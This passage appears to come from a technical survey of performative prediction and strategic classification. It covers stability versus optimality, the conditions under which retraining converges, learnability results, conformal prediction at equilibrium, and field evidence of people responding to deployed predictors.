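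In Kühne and colleagues' game, the learner must choose a predictor before seeing how people respond. It knows which features people can change, but may know little about what they want or how hard each change is for them. One cautious option is to predict using only the causes of the outcome, because people can then change the prediction only by changing something that affects the outcome.

The team proves that another set of features, the "stable blanket", is at least as good for two common kinds of objective. This set can also include effects of the outcome that people can't manipulate. For example, a health insurer predicting illness could use smoking, which is a cause, and a laboratory test, which reveals an effect, but not the symptoms that customers report. If customers are honest, leaving out these symptoms loses information. The learner needs to know the causal structure or estimate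 it from data collected under several conditions.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced a more general framework, performative prediction, in 2020. It covers any change in the data caused by deploying a model, whether or not anyone intends it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that developers often experience these effects as distribution shift.

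Let θ be the deployed model and D(θ) the distribution of data that follows. The function D is called the distribution map. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on its own distribution:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, distinguish two goals:

$$\theta_{S}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{S})}[\ell(z;\theta)],\qquad \theta_{O}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{PR}(\theta).$$

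A model θ_S is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it gives the same model. A model θ_O is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast θ of the probability that a concert will sell out. A high forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets, and the true probability is 0.2 + 0.4θ. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 otherwise. On any fixed distribution, the best forecast is the actual frequency of sellouts, so retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.4θ.

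| Round | Forecast θ | Actual frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.312 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.325 | 0.219 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

Retraining settles at θ = 1/3, where the forecast matches the frequency. But the performative risk is 0.2 + 0.2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the latest data but raises the performative risk, because the new forecast makes the outcome harder to predict. The optimal forecast of 0 is too low, since a fifth of concerts still sell out, so a newspaper that wants honest forecasts would prefer the stable forecast of 1/3.

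### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues gave a condition under which retraining always reaches a single stable point. It involves three constants:

- ε limits how fast the data change with the model. The Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′.
- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of θ.

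If εβ/γ is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the concert example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so the distance shrinks to 40% of its previous value each round.

Retraining can fail to converge when the factor reaches 1. Suppose an app forecasts congestion on a road with probability θ, and enough drivers avoid the road in response that the true probability is 1 − θ. After a forecast of 0.2, the frequency of congestion is 0.8, and after a forecast of 0.8, it is 0.2. Retraining alternates between these two forecasts and never reaches the stable forecast of 0.5.

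The curvature condition rarely holds for the weights of a neural network. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions, which are what people see, and does not require the loss to be convex in the weights. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model shared by many clients, such as hospitals or phones. Its convergence condition depends on a weighted average of the clients' sensitivities, so one very reactive client does not necessarily prevent convergence.

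### What the general framework leaves open

Many earlier formulations amount to particular choices of the distribution map.

| Formulation | What happens after the learner deploys h |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | The distribution stays the same |
| Shift with other causes | The distribution becomes some Q that does not depend on h |
| Adversarial perturbations | Each x becomes a permitted z that h mislabels, if there is one |
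| Strategic classification | Each x becomes the cheapest accepted input, if it costs less than the gain |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | The inputs stay the same, but the labels move towards h's predictions |

Performative risk equals robust risk when the map is the one in the third row and the loss counts errors. But a learner can't work out how to minimise performative risk from the general definition alone. If the map can be anything, the learner can't use data from one deployed model to predict what would happen under another.

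A learner that knows the map, as the lender does when it knows what raising a score costs, can train on simulated responses without trying models on real people. Otherwise, it may estimate the map by deploying several models and observing the results, but the estimate will contain errors and each trial affects real people. It may instead assume only that the data change slowly with the model, as in the convergence condition. Retraining can then find a stable point, though not necessarily the best one. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer can check whether a model is stable using only the distribution it induces, but must know how every other model would perform if deployed to check whether it is optimal.

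### Learning from data collected before deployment

A developer usually trains on data that no deployed model has yet influenced. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, ask when such data are enough. In their main model, the prediction changes the probability of the label:

$$\Pr_{\text{after}}[Y=1\mid x]=\alpha(h(x))\Pr_{\text{before}}[Y=1\mid x]+\beta(h(x)).$$

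The functions α and β each take one value for a positive prediction and another for a negative one. Given these four numbers, the learner can compute an unbiased estimate of any predictor's performative risk from the original data. The paper proves that every class that is agnostically PAC learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under this kind of response.

A model with low performative risk can still lead to bad outcomes. Suppose a patient's disease has a 40% chance of progressing, but stress from a pessimistic forecast would raise this to 70%. An optimistic forecast is wrong 40% of the time and a pessimistic one only 30%, so a learner that minimises performative risk gives the pessimistic forecast. In Kirev and colleagues' simulations, accuracy approached 100% when the effect was strong, because the method had learned to predict labels that its own predictions guaranteed.

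Repeated retraining did not always work, even with full knowledge of how people respond to the model. In one simulation based on credit data, it alternated between two classifiers. There, a borrower with a 50% chance of default has a 40% chance after a prediction of default and a 76% chance after a prediction of repayment, so each retraining reverses the prediction. Directly minimising performative risk settles on predicting default, which is wrong 60% of the time, compared with 76% for predicting repayment.

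If the learner knows only an interval for each of the four numbers, more data cannot remove the resulting error. Kirev and colleagues show that when the intervals' lengths add up to 0.2, any learner can, with probability at least one half, end up with a risk at least five percentage points above the lowest possible.

The positive result also extends to changes in the inputs, provided that no example's probability grows by more than a fixed factor. The lending example breaks this condition, because many applicants move to a score of exactly 640, which almost nobody had before.

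### When the training sample also responds

A company may test a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. Both groups may react to its predictions, possibly in different ways. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample, assuming only a limit on how fast the data change and standard conditions on the loss.

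In the worst case, the drivers in the test behave as the app predicts, which makes it look accurate, while everyone else does the opposite. The proof compares the lowest loss in a Wasserstein ball around the sample with the highest loss in a ball around the population, whereas distributionally robust optimisation uses only the highest loss.

The bounds grow with the share of people who change, so a model that affects more people also makes it harder to learn about everyone else. Retraining on the altered sample weakens the guarantee further, and the first model has the tightest bound. Later rounds still help estimate what share of the population will respond.

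Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records, in which 1,816 of 60,147 newly unemployed people (3%) changed at least one recorded feature within 14 days. For a model that predicts long-term unemployment, their bound on the gap between population and sample loss is about 0.30, with 0.29 from these changes and 0.01 from sampling. Guessing 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69 on the same scale, so the bound is informative but loose. The changes may have had causes other than the model's predictions, so the 3% figure does not measure how people respond to them.

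### Prediction sets at a stable point

A model can return a set of labels instead of a single one, so that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, say 90%. Conformal prediction is a standard way to calibrate such sets on held-out data, but it assumes that new examples come from the same distribution. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask when the probability guarantee can hold at a stable point.

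The answer depends on L, which limits how fast, in total variation distance, the distribution changes with the model. If L is 1 or more, no method with a finite amount of data can always give a valid and useful set. In one environment used in the proof, the frequency of an outcome is always one percentage point above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99%. In the other, it is always one point below, down to a minimum of 1%. The two differ by at most two points at any forecast, but retraining leads to 99% in the first and 1% in the second. A learner without enough data to tell them apart has to include both outcomes in its set, which makes the set useless. More data would reveal a gap of this size, but the proof works for any gap, however small.

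If L is below 1, valid and useful sets are possible, but they require about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, or 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9.

In the paper's lending model, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a loan changes the probability of default by 0.2. If applicants are spread evenly, L is 0.2 and the lender needs about 1.6 times as much data. If applicants are four times as dense near the cutoff, L is 0.8 and the lender needs 25 times as much.

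The model only has to be approximately stable. If it is within 0.02 of the stable point and L is 0.5, calibrating on fresh data collected after its deployment guarantees at least 89% coverage at the stable point, instead of 90%.

### Evidence from the field

Most of these experiments simulate the response, so they do not show how people behave. Direct evidence is much scarcer. Kühne and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues on car insurers that monitor customers' driving for a limited time to set their premiums. Drivers changed their behaviour while monitored, which made the insurers' predictions worse.

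Camacho and Conover (2011) studied a poverty score that Colombia used to allocate welfare. After local officials received the formula, the number of households scoring just within the eligibility limit jumped. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) found that decision rules did better than those from standard machine learning when they accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change.

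Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how the order of search results affects what people choose, a response that involves no gaming. They used a browser extension to rearrange results randomly and estimated the effect from tens of thousands of clicks. Such experiments measure part of the distribution map directly, but researchers must be able to vary what real users see.
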